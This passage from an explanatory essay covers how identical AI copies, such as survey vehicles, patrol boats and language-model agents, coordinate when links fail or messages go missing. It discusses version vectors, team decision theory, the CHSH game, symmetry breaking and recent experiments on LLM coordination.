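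Plans need a different method, because the newer plan is not necessarily the better informed. Each vehicle can keep two counters, one for the plan changes it knows North has made and one for those it knows South has made. Suppose both had $(4, 3)$ when the link failed. North then made two changes and has $(6, 3)$, while South made one and has $(4, 4)$. Each is ahead on one counter, so each changed the plan without knowing what the other had done. If South had made no changes, it would still have $(4, 3)$ and could adopt North's plan. Engineers call these counters a version vector, and the method works even if the vehicles' clocks disagree.

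Once both copies have the same information, they can arrive at the same new division of the remaining work with little discussion. Neither has a reputation to defend, whereas two human crews might argue over who claimed the square first. The copies still need a tie-break, such as a vehicle number, or both might give way on the same task.

Promises to outsiders are harder to settle. Suppose both vehicles surfaced at five o'clock, and each promised the cable company a second pass over square 11 at seven. The vehicles can agree that South will withdraw, but someone also has to tell the company. If the company has already sent a boat to meet South there, it may be better for North to withdraw, even if North has more battery left.

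Exchanging messages cannot reconcile actions the vehicles have already taken. Averaging weight changes can combine what two copies have learned, but it cannot replace one of their two cores from square 11 with one from square 4. A database can often restore an earlier state after a conflict, whereas North and South would have to return to the ship for new equipment and lose a day.

The owner could have prevented the duplicate by assigning square 11 to North whenever the link is down. But then, if North had sunk, nobody would have taken that core. The CAP theorem describes the same choice in distributed databases. When the link between two machines fails, the machines must either refuse some requests or risk giving inconsistent answers.

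Which risk to take depends on what each mistake costs. Let $p$ be South's estimate of the probability that North will not take the core, $G$ the cost of having no core from square 11 and $D$ the cost of a duplicate. South should go there only if

$$pG > (1-p)D.$$

If a missing core is three times as bad as a duplicate, South should go once it thinks there is more than a 25% chance that North will not take the core. South believed North was fine, so under this rule it would probably have stayed away and kept its core for the mud in square 4.

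## What copies can achieve with no communication at all

The rule that would have kept South away from square 11 works without a link, because South only has to know the rule and make its own estimate of how North is doing. An owner can write many such rules before launch, and copies can follow them without exchanging messages.

### A rule for every observation

Brandenburger and La Mura (2011), in *Team Decision Problems with Classical and Quantum Signals*, define a team as a group of agents with common goals, whose members have different information because they are in different places. Suppose the team is two copies. The world produces a pair of observations $(x_1, x_2)$ with probability $P(x_1, x_2)$. Copy 1 sees only $x_1$ and copy 2 sees only $x_2$. Each chooses its action by a rule fixed in advance, $a_1 = f_1(x_1)$ and $a_2 = f_2(x_2)$, and both receive the same payoff $V$. On average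 they get

$$\sum_{x_1,\,x_2} P(x_1, x_2)\; V\big(f_1(x_1),\, f_2(x_2),\, x_1,\, x_2\big).$$

The best joint rule is the pair $f_1, f_2$ that maximizes this sum. Copies can follow it faithfully, whereas a human crew might depart from it out of fear, ambition or tiredness.

Even if the copies obey perfectly, no rule can make copy 2 respond to something that only copy 1 has seen, because $x_1$ does not appear in $f_2$. Copy 2 can sometimes guess $x_1$ from its own observation, for example if both copies are in the same storm.

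The copies could also load a shared list of random numbers before they leave, and let the next number decide which pair of rules to use. This cannot raise their best expected payoff, because the result would be an average over several pairs of rules, and always using the best pair would do at least as well. Brandenburger and La Mura prove this for teams whose members have distinct roles, provided the random numbers are independent of the state of the world. Random numbers still help against an enemy who tries to predict the copies, as in frequency hopping.

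### Two boats and two entrances

Physicists use a small team problem called the CHSH game, named for its four inventors' initials, to find out what separated parties can and cannot do. For example, suppose two copies steer patrol boats that guard a harbour with a north and a south entrance. Each boat's sonar reads "quiet" or "alarm" with equal chance, independently of the other's. If both sonars read "alarm", there are intruders at both entrances and the boats must split up. Otherwise, they should go to the same entrance, because a lone boat is vulnerable. The copies have to choose immediately.

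Each copy has four possible rules, which makes 16 pairs. The table gives the chance of success for each pair.

| Boat 1's rule | Boat 2: always north | Boat 2: always south | Boat 2: north if quiet, south if alarm | Boat 2: south if quiet, north if alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always north | 75% | 25% | 75% | 25% |
| Always south | 25% | 75% | 25% | 75% |
| North if quiet, south if alarm | 75% | 25% | 25% | 75% |
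| South if quiet, north if alarm | 25% | 75% | 75% | 25% |

No pair of strategies does better than 75%. For the boats to succeed whenever at most one sonar reads "alarm", boat 1's choice on "quiet" must match both of boat 2's choices, and its choice on "alarm" must match boat 2's choice on "quiet". All four choices are then the same, so the boats also stay together when both sonars read "alarm" and they should split up. One of the best pairs has both boats ignore their sonars and always go north.

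One transmitted bit raises the success rate to 100%. Boat 1 reports its sonar reading and goes north. Boat 2 goes south if both readings are "alarm" and north otherwise. *Can relativity be considered complete* notes that one bit is enough because the other party's observation is only one bit. Even the worst jammed link in the earlier examples, at 20 bits per second, could deliver that bit in a twentieth of a second.

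### What entangled particles add

Quantum physics allows a success rate above 75% but below 100%. Two particles are entangled if their joint state links the results of measurements on them in ways that no instructions prepared in advance could reproduce. *Consequences and Limits of Nonlocal Strategies* (Cleve, Høyer and colleagues, 2010) describes a method the two boats could use. Each boat carries one particle of an entangled pair, measures it at an angle that depends on its sonar reading, and goes north or south according to the result.

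| | Angle if quiet | Angle if alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Boat 1 | 0° | 45° |
| Boat 2 | 22.5° | −22.5° |

The two results agree with a probability equal to the squared cosine of the difference between the angles. That difference is 67.5° if both sonars read "alarm" and 22.5° in every other case. The boats therefore make the right choice with probability

$$\cos^2(22.5^\circ) \approx 85.4\%$$

whatever the readings are, and no other use of entanglement does better.

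The particles carry no message. Boat 2 goes north half the time whatever boat 1 has seen or done, so neither boat learns anything about the other. Ding and Xu (2026), in *Quantum Telepathy*, stress that their title does not mean communication faster than light. According to *The Communication Cost of Simulating Bell Correlations*, two parties with shared random numbers can exactly reproduce the results of such measurements on a pair of this kind by sending one bit, so the particles help no more than that one bit would.

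Entanglement gives a larger relative advantage when the copies have to succeed many times. Suppose they see the readings for $n$ rounds all at once and have to get every round right. Ambainis (2026) proved in *Optimal bounds on the classical value of the repeated CHSH game* that their chance is at most about $0.809^n$ without entanglement, while entangled copies can reach about $0.854^n$. For ten rounds, that is 12% without entanglement and 21% with it.

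High-frequency trading is the leading candidate for a practical use, because programs at different exchanges must act before a signal can pass between them. Ding and Jiang (2024), in *Coordinating Decisions via Quantum Telepathy*, consider a market maker with one program at the New York Stock Exchange and another at Nasdaq, each trading a different share. Each program posts a buy order and a sell order in quick succession, and the one posted first is more likely to be filled. The two share prices usually move together, so the programs limit the firm's risk when one posts its buy order first and the other posts its sell order first. If both see a sign that the prices have started to move in opposite directions, they should post the same kind of order first. This problem has the same structure as the boats' problem, with "alike" and "differently" swapped.

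In the simplest version of this model, entanglement helps only if each program sees the sign between 29% and 71% of the time. Each program must also receive its particle of light in more than two thirds of attempts, but only about a third of the particles would get through the best optical fibre from a source halfway between the exchanges. Ding and Jiang therefore suggest storing entangled particles at each exchange, in about 4,300 quantum memories for a million decisions per second. In one of their worked examples, where 95% of the particles arrive, entanglement raises the average score from 0.790 to 0.792. They call the scenario a toy model and say that real trading data would be needed to determine its value.

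Zhu, Pankovich and colleagues at the quantum computing company IonQ ran such a test in November 2026, described in *Testing Quantum Advantage in High-Frequency Trading with Market-Derived Nonlocal Games* (2026). They replayed trading in the shares of three chip makers on 20 volatile days. Two programs watched different pairs of exchanges, with one exchange in common, and each decided whether to take an opportunity or hold back. The researchers used the replays to find the payoff for every combination of decisions, then calculated the best result without entanglement and an upper limit on the result with it.

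They could not resolve a difference at the interaction strengths they measured in the market. When both programs went after the same share, the collision cost them up to about $2.60, and the measured benefit of trading different shares was about a cent. Simulated entanglement raised profits only after the researchers added artificial trading opportunities and made the interactions much stronger. With a penalty of $200 per collision and a bonus of $50 for trading different shares, the gain was 8%. The negative result is more credible because IonQ would benefit from a positive one, but it covers only one trading strategy and three shares.

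Any gain from entanglement would also have to appear before conditions change. *Operational criteria for quantum advantage in latency-constrained nonlocal games* points out that over a short run, programs without entanglement may do better by luck.

The case for using entanglement is even weaker for vehicles in the field. Ding and Xu suggest that drones mapping an underwater cave could use it to choose among several meeting points. The drones would have to keep their particles entangled until they needed them, possibly for hours. In a problem like the harbour example, they would gain about ten percentage points, which is less than a brief acoustic signal would give them.

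### Telling identical copies apart

In many of the 16 pairs of rules in the harbour example, the boats follow different rules. Two copies with the same weights and the same context will follow the same rule. This does no harm in the harbour, where "always north" for both boats is among the best pairs, but it is a serious handicap when the copies need to do different things.

Suppose ten copies steer robots out of a burning warehouse with ten exits, each wide enough for one robot. If the copies all have the same input and no source of randomness, they all send their robots to the same exit. *Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination* (2026) gives the smallest case, in which two identical robots midway between two charging bays always pick the same bay, though each bay can serve only one robot. *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (Patil, Malegaonkar and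 Christensen, 2026) traces the general result to Dana Angluin's 1980 proof that identical deterministic processors cannot take on different roles.

Choosing at random helps only a little. If $N$ copies draw independently from the same distribution over $K$ exits, the chance that they all pick different ones is at most

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{K}\right)\left(1 - \frac{2}{K}\right)\cdots\left(1 - \frac{N-1}{K}\right),$$

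as Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Theory of Scene*. That is 50% for two copies and two exits, 3.8% for five and five, and 0.04% for ten and ten. More intelligent copies cannot beat this limit as long as they all draw from the same distribution. Meeting at one place is the opposite case, because copies that follow the same fixed rule from the same input always meet, and randomness only drives them apart.

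*For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) describes two identical taxis and two groups of passengers, one going home and one going to work. The team earns 2 if the taxis serve different groups and 1 if both go to the same group. If each taxi chooses by tossing a coin, the team earns 1.5 on average. Neither taxi can raise that average by changing only its own strategy, because the other's coin toss makes both choices equally good.

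Sometimes identical copies should not try to divide the work. In another example from Emmons and colleagues, ten robots earn 1 if they all take action *a*, and very slightly more if exactly one takes *b* and the other nine take *c*. If the robots choose independently between *b* and *c* with the same probabilities, they get exactly one *b* at most 39% of the time and otherwise earn nothing, so they do better by all taking *a*.

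Random numbers can therefore help copies that cannot tell themselves apart, because they partly make up for the lack of assigned roles, but they cannot improve on the best joint rule. Brandenburger and La Mura give the example of a two-step job. Two workers arrive one after the other, and neither knows whether the other has already been there. The team earns 4 if they do the steps in order, 1 if both do step one, and nothing if the earlier worker starts with step two. If both follow the same fixed rule, the best they can earn is 1. If each tosses a fair coin, they average 1.25, and if their coins always land on opposite sides, they average 2. If a timetable told each of them who comes first, they would earn 4 every time.

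A serial number does the same for the robots in the warehouse. If one copy's context includes "you are unit 7" and the rule is that each unit takes the exit with its own number, all ten get out. The weights are still identical, but the inputs differ in a way that every copy knows about. Terry, Grammel and colleagues (2020) prove in *Parameter Sharing For Heterogeneous Agents in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that adding such an indicator lets agents with one shared network learn the best policies, even when these differ between agents. People in human teams have always had names, ranks and posts to distinguish them, and a few bytes assigned in advance give copies the same advantage.

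Besides labels, the copies need a rule that turns labels into tasks, and they must apply it to the same picture of the scene. Yuan and colleagues note that calling one agent "Leader" does not specify which targets belong to it. Suppose unit 5 is to take the fifth target from the west. If its camera misses the westernmost target, it counts wrongly and takes unit 6's target. Assigning numbered squares on a map loaded before departure is safer, because the numbers do not depend on what each copy can see.

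Fixed roles also fail when a copy is lost, as they would have at square 11 if the owner had reserved it for North and North had sunk. Patil and colleagues avoid this by having each agent broadcast a new random number at every step and ranking whichever agents are present by their numbers. Cut-off copies cannot use this method because they cannot broadcast.

### Clocks, landmarks and visible movements

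Copies with synchronised clocks can act at the same moment without a signal. They can also take turns at a risky job, such as transmitting, by changing roles every hour. A clock accurate to one part in a million drifts by less than a tenth of a second a day, which is good enough for most movements of boats and vehicles. Similarly, the programs in IonQ's test divided the day into windows with boundaries fixed in advance, and each program used the exchange's timestamp to work out which window a price belonged to. Two signals that belong together can still fall on opposite sides of a boundary. If they are 0.2 milliseconds apart and the windows last 100 milliseconds, this happens about 0.2% of the time.

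Copies can use a clock to decide when to act, but to know whether the plan still makes sense they need new information, which can come from something they can all see. Random numbers raise the team's payoff unless they are unrelated to the state of the world. In an example from Brandenburger and La Mura, a coin that always matches the state of the world doubles the team's expected payoff, from 1/2 to 1. In the harbour, the boats would succeed every time if both could see a fire whenever there were intruders at both entrances.

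Such a signal works well only if every copy sees it and can count on the others having seen it. If fog hides the fire from one boat, the boats may stay together when they should split up. Sunrise and the tide are hard to miss, but they don't depend on whether intruders are present. An enemy might also light a fire to trigger the plan.

Copies can also learn from each other's movements. Suppose boat 1 goes north if its sonar is quiet and south if it reads "alarm", and boat 2 can wait and watch. Boat 2 then learns boat 1's reading, the one bit it was missing, from the way boat 1 turns. It goes the same way as boat 1 unless both sonars read "alarm", in which case it goes north. The boats then succeed every time, but boat 2 starts late and anyone else watching can read the turn too.

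A shared policy makes movements easier to interpret. Suppose there is a 10% chance of mines in a harbour, and a copy always turns away if it sees mines and does so 2% of the time for other reasons. If another copy sees it turn away, the chance of mines rises to

$$\frac{0.1}{0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.02} = 85\%.$$

If the boat had a human captain who turned away 10% of the time for other reasons, the chance would rise only to 53%. These figures are invented, but a copy can estimate the real ones from its own policy.

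Identical copies can also separate by watching each other, but only if they react differently to what they see. Two robots that both start in the left bay and switch bays whenever they clash will keep clashing. *LoopBench* (2025) gives language-model agents a record of their neighbours' past choices so that they can notice such a loop. If each robot then tosses a coin to decide whether to switch, about half of the remaining clashes end in each round, and after ten rounds about one pair in a thousand is still clashing.

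### How hard it is to find the best rules

The harbour problem has 16 pairs of rules because each boat makes one observation and one decision. A rule for a longer mission has to give an action for every sequence of observations the copy might make. With two possible observations and two possible actions per step, a mission of $T$ steps has $2^{T+1} - 2$ such sequences, so each copy has

$$2^{\,2^{T+1} - 2}$$

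possible rules. That is 4 rules for one step, 64 for two, about $5 \times 10^{18}$ for five, and a number with 616 digits for ten.

Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013) proved in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* that planning for two or more separated agents is NEXP-complete. This means it is as hard as any problem whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time. Even an algorithm that avoids trying every possible plan cannot solve every case in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size, and the worst cases probably take doubly exponential time.

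Their proof uses a tiling puzzle that illustrates the difficulty. Each of two agents is shown one position on a huge floor and names a tile for it. If the positions are the same, the tiles must be the same, and if the positions are neighbours, the tiles must fit together. Neither agent knows the other's position, so they can be sure of succeeding only if they have agreed beforehand on a valid pattern for the whole floor. Forty steps are enough to pick the positions on a floor of about a million tiles, and every four more steps double the floor's length and width.

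Planning is easier for agents that share all their observations, though exact methods still take exponential time. A good communication link therefore simplifies planning as well as improving the result.

This theorem applies to every algorithm, including those not yet invented, so it limits even a very capable planner. More computing power would not help much either. If the planner compared every pair of rules, going from five steps to six would multiply the work by about $3 \times 10^{38}$, so a computer a million times faster could not handle even one more step.

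However, the theorem applies to exact solutions in the worst case. Many real missions are far from the worst case, and a capable planner could find much better plans than a human staff could, without proving that they are the best. It could also change the mission to make planning easier. If North and South survey separate squares and share only square 11, they hardly affect each other, so the planner can plan for each almost separately. Armies draw boundaries between units for a similar reason. The planner can work for weeks in a data centre before departure, then load the result into every copy.

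### Predicting another copy

One argument suggests that identical copies could get around these limits by working out what the others are doing. It comes from decision theory and uses a prisoner's dilemma played against a perfect psychological twin. Each player does a little better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do much better if both cooperate than if both betray. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) proposes that an agent should ask which output of its decision procedure would have the best results. The twins use the same procedure and will therefore make the same choice, so on this view both should cooperate. Defenders of causal decision theory, a standard alternative, recommend betrayal on the grounds that one player's choice does not affect the other's.

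Copies on one team already share a payoff, so they have no motive to betray each other. They need only the part of the argument that concerns prediction:

1. The other copy runs the same weights as this one.
2. The same weights give the same output for the same input.
3. This copy can work out what it would do with that input.
4. It therefore knows what the other copy will do.

*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) states the premise that two agents must give the same result if they apply the same decision algorithm *to the same problem*. Copies that have been apart for hours do not face the same problem, because they have seen different things. Random choices in generating text, and beliefs that drift as context accumulates, can make them diverge further.

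A copy can still run its policy on each context $c_2$ that its partner might have, and weight the results by how likely each one is:

$$P(a_2 \mid c_1) = \sum_{c_2} P(c_2 \mid c_1)\, \pi_\theta(a_2 \mid c_2).$$

Because the weights are identical, a copy has the rule by which its partner acts, $\pi_\theta$. But identical weights don't give it $P(c_2 \mid c_1)$, the probability that the partner has seen $c_2$ given that the copy has seen $c_1$, because that probability depends on the world.

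In the harbour example, the 75% limit already assumes that each boat knows the other's rule perfectly, so better knowledge of how its partner thinks cannot raise the limit. If boat 2 goes north when its sonar is quiet and south when it is alarmed, boat 1 can know this and still predict boat 2's move correctly only half the time, because it does not know boat 2's sonar reading. If the two boats' readings always agreed, boat 1 could predict every move.

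Prediction can fail even if both copies have seen the same thing. At the charging bays, one robot might go right because it predicts that the other will go left. The other reasons the same way and also goes right. Yuan and colleagues point out that a copy that predicts an identical teammate only repeats its own reasoning. In tests described in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026), telling language models that their partner was an identical instance made coordination worse.

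The copies can make better use of their shared policy by working out what they would have agreed if they had discussed the problem in advance. Suppose the owner had given no rule for square 11. At three o'clock, South and North could each ask what they would have agreed at ten, just before the link failed, using only what both knew then. Both might conclude that the vehicle with the lower number takes the square, and each would then apply that rule to what it has seen since. Emmons and colleagues compare this way of planning to John Rawls's veil of ignorance, because the planner treats all the robots alike and does not yet know which situation each will face.

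Two human crews could try this, but copies are more likely to reach the same rule, particularly if they reason from identical text and make no random choices. The method works only if they agree on what both of them knew. Suppose South sent "I will take square 11" in the last seconds before the link failed. South does not know whether the message arrived. If it did, North does not know whether South knows that, and the two may reconstruct different agreements.

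## Experiments with language models under missing or late messages

Two copies that cannot communicate and never agreed on a rule may still choose the same option because it stands out. The economist Thomas Schelling called such an option a focal point. Suppose two people win a prize if they name the same number between 1 and 100. Random guesses would match once in a hundred tries on average, but people do much better because many of them name 1, 50 or 100.

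Researchers have tested how well language models coordinate, including when messages arrive late, incomplete or not at all. Models fail to combine what they know even when communication is perfect, so poor communication does not explain all their coordination failures.

### Matching without a message

Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, put 28 multiple-choice questions to more than 20 models. The questions come from earlier experiments with about 50 people each in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Each model answered each question 90 times, with the options in three different orders. If $m_j$ of $n$ answers name option $j$, the chance that two randomly drawn answers match is

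$$\sum_j \frac{m_j(m_j-1)}{n(n-1)}.$$

Aharon and colleagues multiply the rate of agreement by the number of options, so random choice scores about 1, and perfect agreement on a question with five options scores 5.

People who had to match a partner scored 1.85 in Amsterdam and 2.18 in Nottingham. A group of three large Llama models scored 2.24 and 2.50 on the same tasks, and a group of two Qwen models scored 1.92 and 2.14. A mixed group of seven models from three families agreed less, and people clearly beat it in Nottingham. The Llama group combined three different versions, so exact copies would probably match more often.

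The models did badly on questions where people share a sense of what matters. One question offered champagne, chocolate, money, a trophy or nothing as a prize. Two people would have matched 87% of the time, mostly on money, but two models would have matched only 54% of the time. The models chose chocolate most often. When the options were the years 1978 to 1981 and 2000, people tended to expect a partner to choose 2000, while many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime number in the list.

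More reasoning did not help. At higher reasoning settings, GPT-oss-120B often wrote a longer justification and then chose the first option in a list that the researchers had shuffled. It also chose 1978 because Nottingham Forest won the football league that year. Prompting the models to answer as someone from the city raised their scores to the human level or above.

Two copies can match each other's answers without a human sense of what stands out. A prime number works as well as a millennium if both copies think of it. What stands out to people matters when a copy has to match a human crew. When Aharon and colleagues pooled GPT-oss-120B's answers with those of people in Nottingham, the score was 0.87 lower than for the people alone.

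Taking the first option is more dangerous for copies, because it works only if both see the list in the same order. Yuan and colleagues tested this with two instances of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which had to collect eight targets in ten steps. In one version, a target counted only if both instances chose it in the same step. With an ordinary reasoning prompt, they completed 96.7% of 150 episodes. When one instance saw the list in reverse order, they completed none. Two boats could fail in the same way if each sorted the harbours by distance from itself.

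Yuan and colleagues' own prompt, Theory of Scene, asks each instance to work out what the targets require and then how to divide the work among the whole team. With this prompt, the instances completed 93.3% of episodes despite the reversed list, often because both sorted the targets by name.

### Choosing different options

Copies with the same input cannot reliably make different choices, and Yuan and colleagues measured how much a label helps. In another version of their task, each target counted only if exactly one instance chose it. The table gives the share of episodes completed with the Theory of Scene prompt and no randomness in the models' output.

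| How the prompts describe the two instances | Must choose different targets | Must choose the same target |
|---|---|---|
| Identically | 0.7% | 100% |
| As "A0" and "A1" | 92.7% | 100% |
| As "Leader" and "Follower" | 100% | 100% |

At the usual level of randomness, instances with identical descriptions still completed only 12.7% of the episodes in which they had to split up. Labels alone were not enough either, as instances labeled "Leader" and "Follower" completed only 40.7% with an ordinary reasoning prompt.

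These tests were easier than a real loss of contact in one respect, because after every step both instances saw which targets remained, so they could notice a clash and try again. North and South had no such update about square 11.

Players who cannot communicate can use their different positions, instead of labels, to decide who takes what. In a board game that Aharon and colleagues adapted, two players on different squares each assign every disc to one player or the other, without talking. If they disagree about a disc, both receive a penalty. Giving each disc to the nearer player avoids most disagreements. Two people earned about 51 points between them, while a language model paired with recorded human choices earned about 61.

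In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models in about 53,000 runs. They told each instance that the other players ran the same model, let it choose once and allowed no messages. They scored joint results from −1 for the worst to 1 for the best, with 0 for a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice.

Most models scored above zero in two-player games that reward matching. When the players had to choose differently, several open models scored below −0.5, close to the worst possible result. The two commercial models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, avoided this failure. Two instances with identical input could not have done better than random choice, so these models probably used the labels "Player 1" and "Player 2" to choose differently.

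Larger groups did worse. With four to six instances in two teams and three possible actions, nearly all the open models scored below zero in nearly every type of game. Sinishaw and colleagues left the two commercial models out of these games because of cost, so the best models might have done better. They also told each instance to maximise its own reward, which could lower the joint result in games where selfish and shared interests differ.

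### Messages that go missing or arrive incomplete

*When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of damaged links, with more than 29,000 runs. Teams of instances worked on 100 tasks, such as fixing software and administering a website. In each team, one instance gathered evidence, and others checked it and made the final decision. The researchers deleted, delayed, shortened or altered one of the messages, or replaced it with an old one. They used DeepSeek V4 Flash and two smaller Qwen models.

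The arrangement of the team mattered most. When the instances passed messages along a chain or reported to a supervisor, a fault ruined about 97% of the tasks that had succeeded without a fault. In a third arrangement, where the evidence also went directly to the instance that made the final decision, a fault ruined 37% to 62% of such tasks, depending on the model. Switching to this arrangement rescued 19% to 27% of failed runs, while switching models rescued less than 5%.

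The second route helped because the faults the researchers introduced did not affect it. A jammer beside the receiver would block both routes. Zhou and colleagues confirmed that recovery fails when the same fault affects every route the evidence could take.

A receiver can also recover from a missing message by looking again. In 110 runs of the website tasks with DeepSeek, the researchers deleted a result that the team needed. A later step fetched another table in 82 of these runs, and 74 of those 82 succeeded. The other 28 runs all failed. A vehicle can sometimes look again with its own sensors, but only if it can reach the place in question.

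Failures caused by shortened messages were the hardest to notice. Among failures with full records, 76% of those from shortened messages went undetected at the time. When the final evidence did not arrive at all, every failure was detected immediately. The simulated drones that mistook blank messages for real ones had a similar problem. A copy could guard against it by starting each message with the number of items it contains, which adds about a byte.

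The failure rates probably overstate the practical harm. In one case, the team gave the right answer, but the run counted as a failure because the supporting evidence was missing. The effect of a fault depended heavily on the task. In the arrangement with a second route, altered content caused 99.6% of shopping tasks to fail but only 3.1% of programming tasks, while shortened messages caused every programming task to fail.

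### Late messages between agents with separate aims

Nishimoto, Asatani and Sakata (2026) studied delay on its own in *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays*. Two agents played a prisoner's dilemma for 60 seconds and could change their choice every second. Each earned 3 if both cooperated, 1 if both betrayed, and 5 if it alone betrayed. A change took 0 to 20 seconds to register and become visible to the other agent. Both agents ran the same model, either GPT-5-mini or Claude Sonnet 4.

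Mutual cooperation was most common without delay. It fell substantially at delays of 5 and 10 seconds, then partly recovered at 15 and 20. Nishimoto and colleagues attribute the fall to slower retaliation, which makes betrayal more tempting. At longer delays the temptation grows, but each round of betrayal and revenge takes so long that fewer occur. A simple simulation that combined these two effects produced the same pattern.

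The recovery might have been smaller in a longer game. With a delay of 20 seconds, a betrayal in the first second becomes visible after 20 seconds and the revenge after 40. The researchers measured cooperation only in the last 20 seconds, when a third move could barely affect the result. They also ran only ten trials per condition, all with the same personality settings, which made the agents quick to forgive.

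The researchers told each agent to maximise its own reward. Copies that share an aim gain nothing by exploiting each other, so the fall in cooperation does not directly apply to them. Such copies could still misread a late reply, as one agent may have done. After betraying its partner, it saw no retaliation and concluded that the partner was patient, although delay could also have explained the lack of response. Copies with a shared aim could similarly take silence as consent to a new plan.

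### Divided information over a working link

If copies with a perfect link acted as one agent, dividing information among them would make no difference. *LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 180 tasks. In some tasks, two instances of a model planned a menu, and in others, three instances divided up jobs. Each instance saw only part of the information, and they could talk for up to six rounds. For comparison, a single instance of the same model was given all the information.

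The table gives the average score without calculation tools, as a percentage of the best possible score. The first figure is for the group and the second is for the single instance.

| Model | Menu from numbers | Menu from descriptions | Dividing up jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 96 / 97 | 56 / 91 | 80 / 92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 88 / 97 | 78 / 92 | 53 / 80 |
| GLM-4.7 | 92 / 96 | 65 / 76 | 60 / 59 |
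| GPT-4.1-mini | 12 / 95 | 28 / 85 | 50 / 41 |
| Qwen3-30B | 29 / 92 | 30 / 81 | 55 / 57 |

GPT-5.1 lost almost none of its score when the information was numerical, but more than a third when the information described the guests. In the guest task, 40% of its menus broke a constraint and scored zero. Weaker models often lost most of their score. GPT-4.1-mini, however, did slightly better as a group than alone at dividing up jobs, and Wang and colleagues suggest that discussion sometimes helps instances catch errors.

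These models date from 2025 and ran with extended reasoning switched off, so current models may lose less. But even with identical weights and a perfect link, the instances did not always combine what they knew.

Human groups have the same weakness, which psychologists study with hidden-profile tasks. In these tasks, the group can find the best answer only by combining facts that different members hold. *Consilience* (2026) cites an analysis of many such studies, which found that people spend much more time discussing facts everyone has than facts only one member has. Groups of language models show many of the same failures on HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden-profile tasks. In the version that *BASIS* (2026) describes, three or four agents discuss each task for eight rounds.

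Better messages do not necessarily improve coordination. In *CRAFT* (Nath, VanderHoeven and Krishnaswamy, 2026), three instances each saw one side of a block structure and instructed a builder, which placed or removed one block per turn. The researchers tested 15 models on 20 structures. After 20 turns, Gemini-3-Flash had 72% of the blocks right and the small open model Mistral-7B had 67%, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 had 33%. As a group, the commercial models wrote better messages than the open ones but made less progress.

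Nath and colleagues attribute much of this to what they call correction spirals. Each instance asked the builder to remove blocks that looked wrong from its side, so the builder kept removing blocks instead of finishing the structure. How far a model exceeded the necessary number of removals accounted for 61% of the variation in progress between models.

The result may depend on the builder, which was always GPT-4o-mini. It saw only the current turn's instructions and chose from up to five legal moves. A more capable builder with a memory of earlier turns might have resolved the conflicting requests.

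Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, asked what copies should send when they cannot send everything. Suppose two copies must decide whether to go ahead, and three facts $b_1$, $b_2$ and $b_3$ are each equally likely to be $+1$ or $-1$. Copy 1 knows $b_1$ and $b_3$, and copy 2 knows $b_2$. Going ahead is right with probability

$$0.5 + 0.20\,b_1 + 0.15\,b_1b_2 + 0.10\,b_1b_2b_3.$$

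If the copies exchange only recommendations, copy 1 first recommends the action that $b_1$ favours. Copy 2's fact, $b_2$, changes its confidence but never reverses the recommendation, so copy 2 repeats what copy 1 sent. Copy 1 therefore learns nothing about $b_2$, and the copies choose the worse action whenever $b_2 = -1$ and $b_3 = +1$, which happens a quarter of the time. If copy 2 instead sends its probability, for example 55% rather than 85%, copy 1 can work out $b_2$ and always choose the better action.

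Real models benefited less, because their stated probabilities were unreliable. Shi and colleagues gave two instances different halves of a maze map and ran 30 mazes ten times each with four OpenAI models. Sending probabilities was generally no better than sending a proposed move. When a small program used past results to correct the probabilities, average success at least doubled after four rounds. For GPT-5.4-nano, much of this gain came from a simple pattern in the mazes: the correct move was down or right 97% of the time. GPT-5 gained somewhat more than this pattern could explain.

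Sending more text did not help. GPT-5.4-nano instances that passed on their full responses solved almost no mazes, although a single instance with the whole map solved more than 85%. A probability in whole percent takes only seven bits, so even a badly jammed link could carry it. An owner could fit the correction before the copies depart, and copies with the same weights could probably all use the same one.
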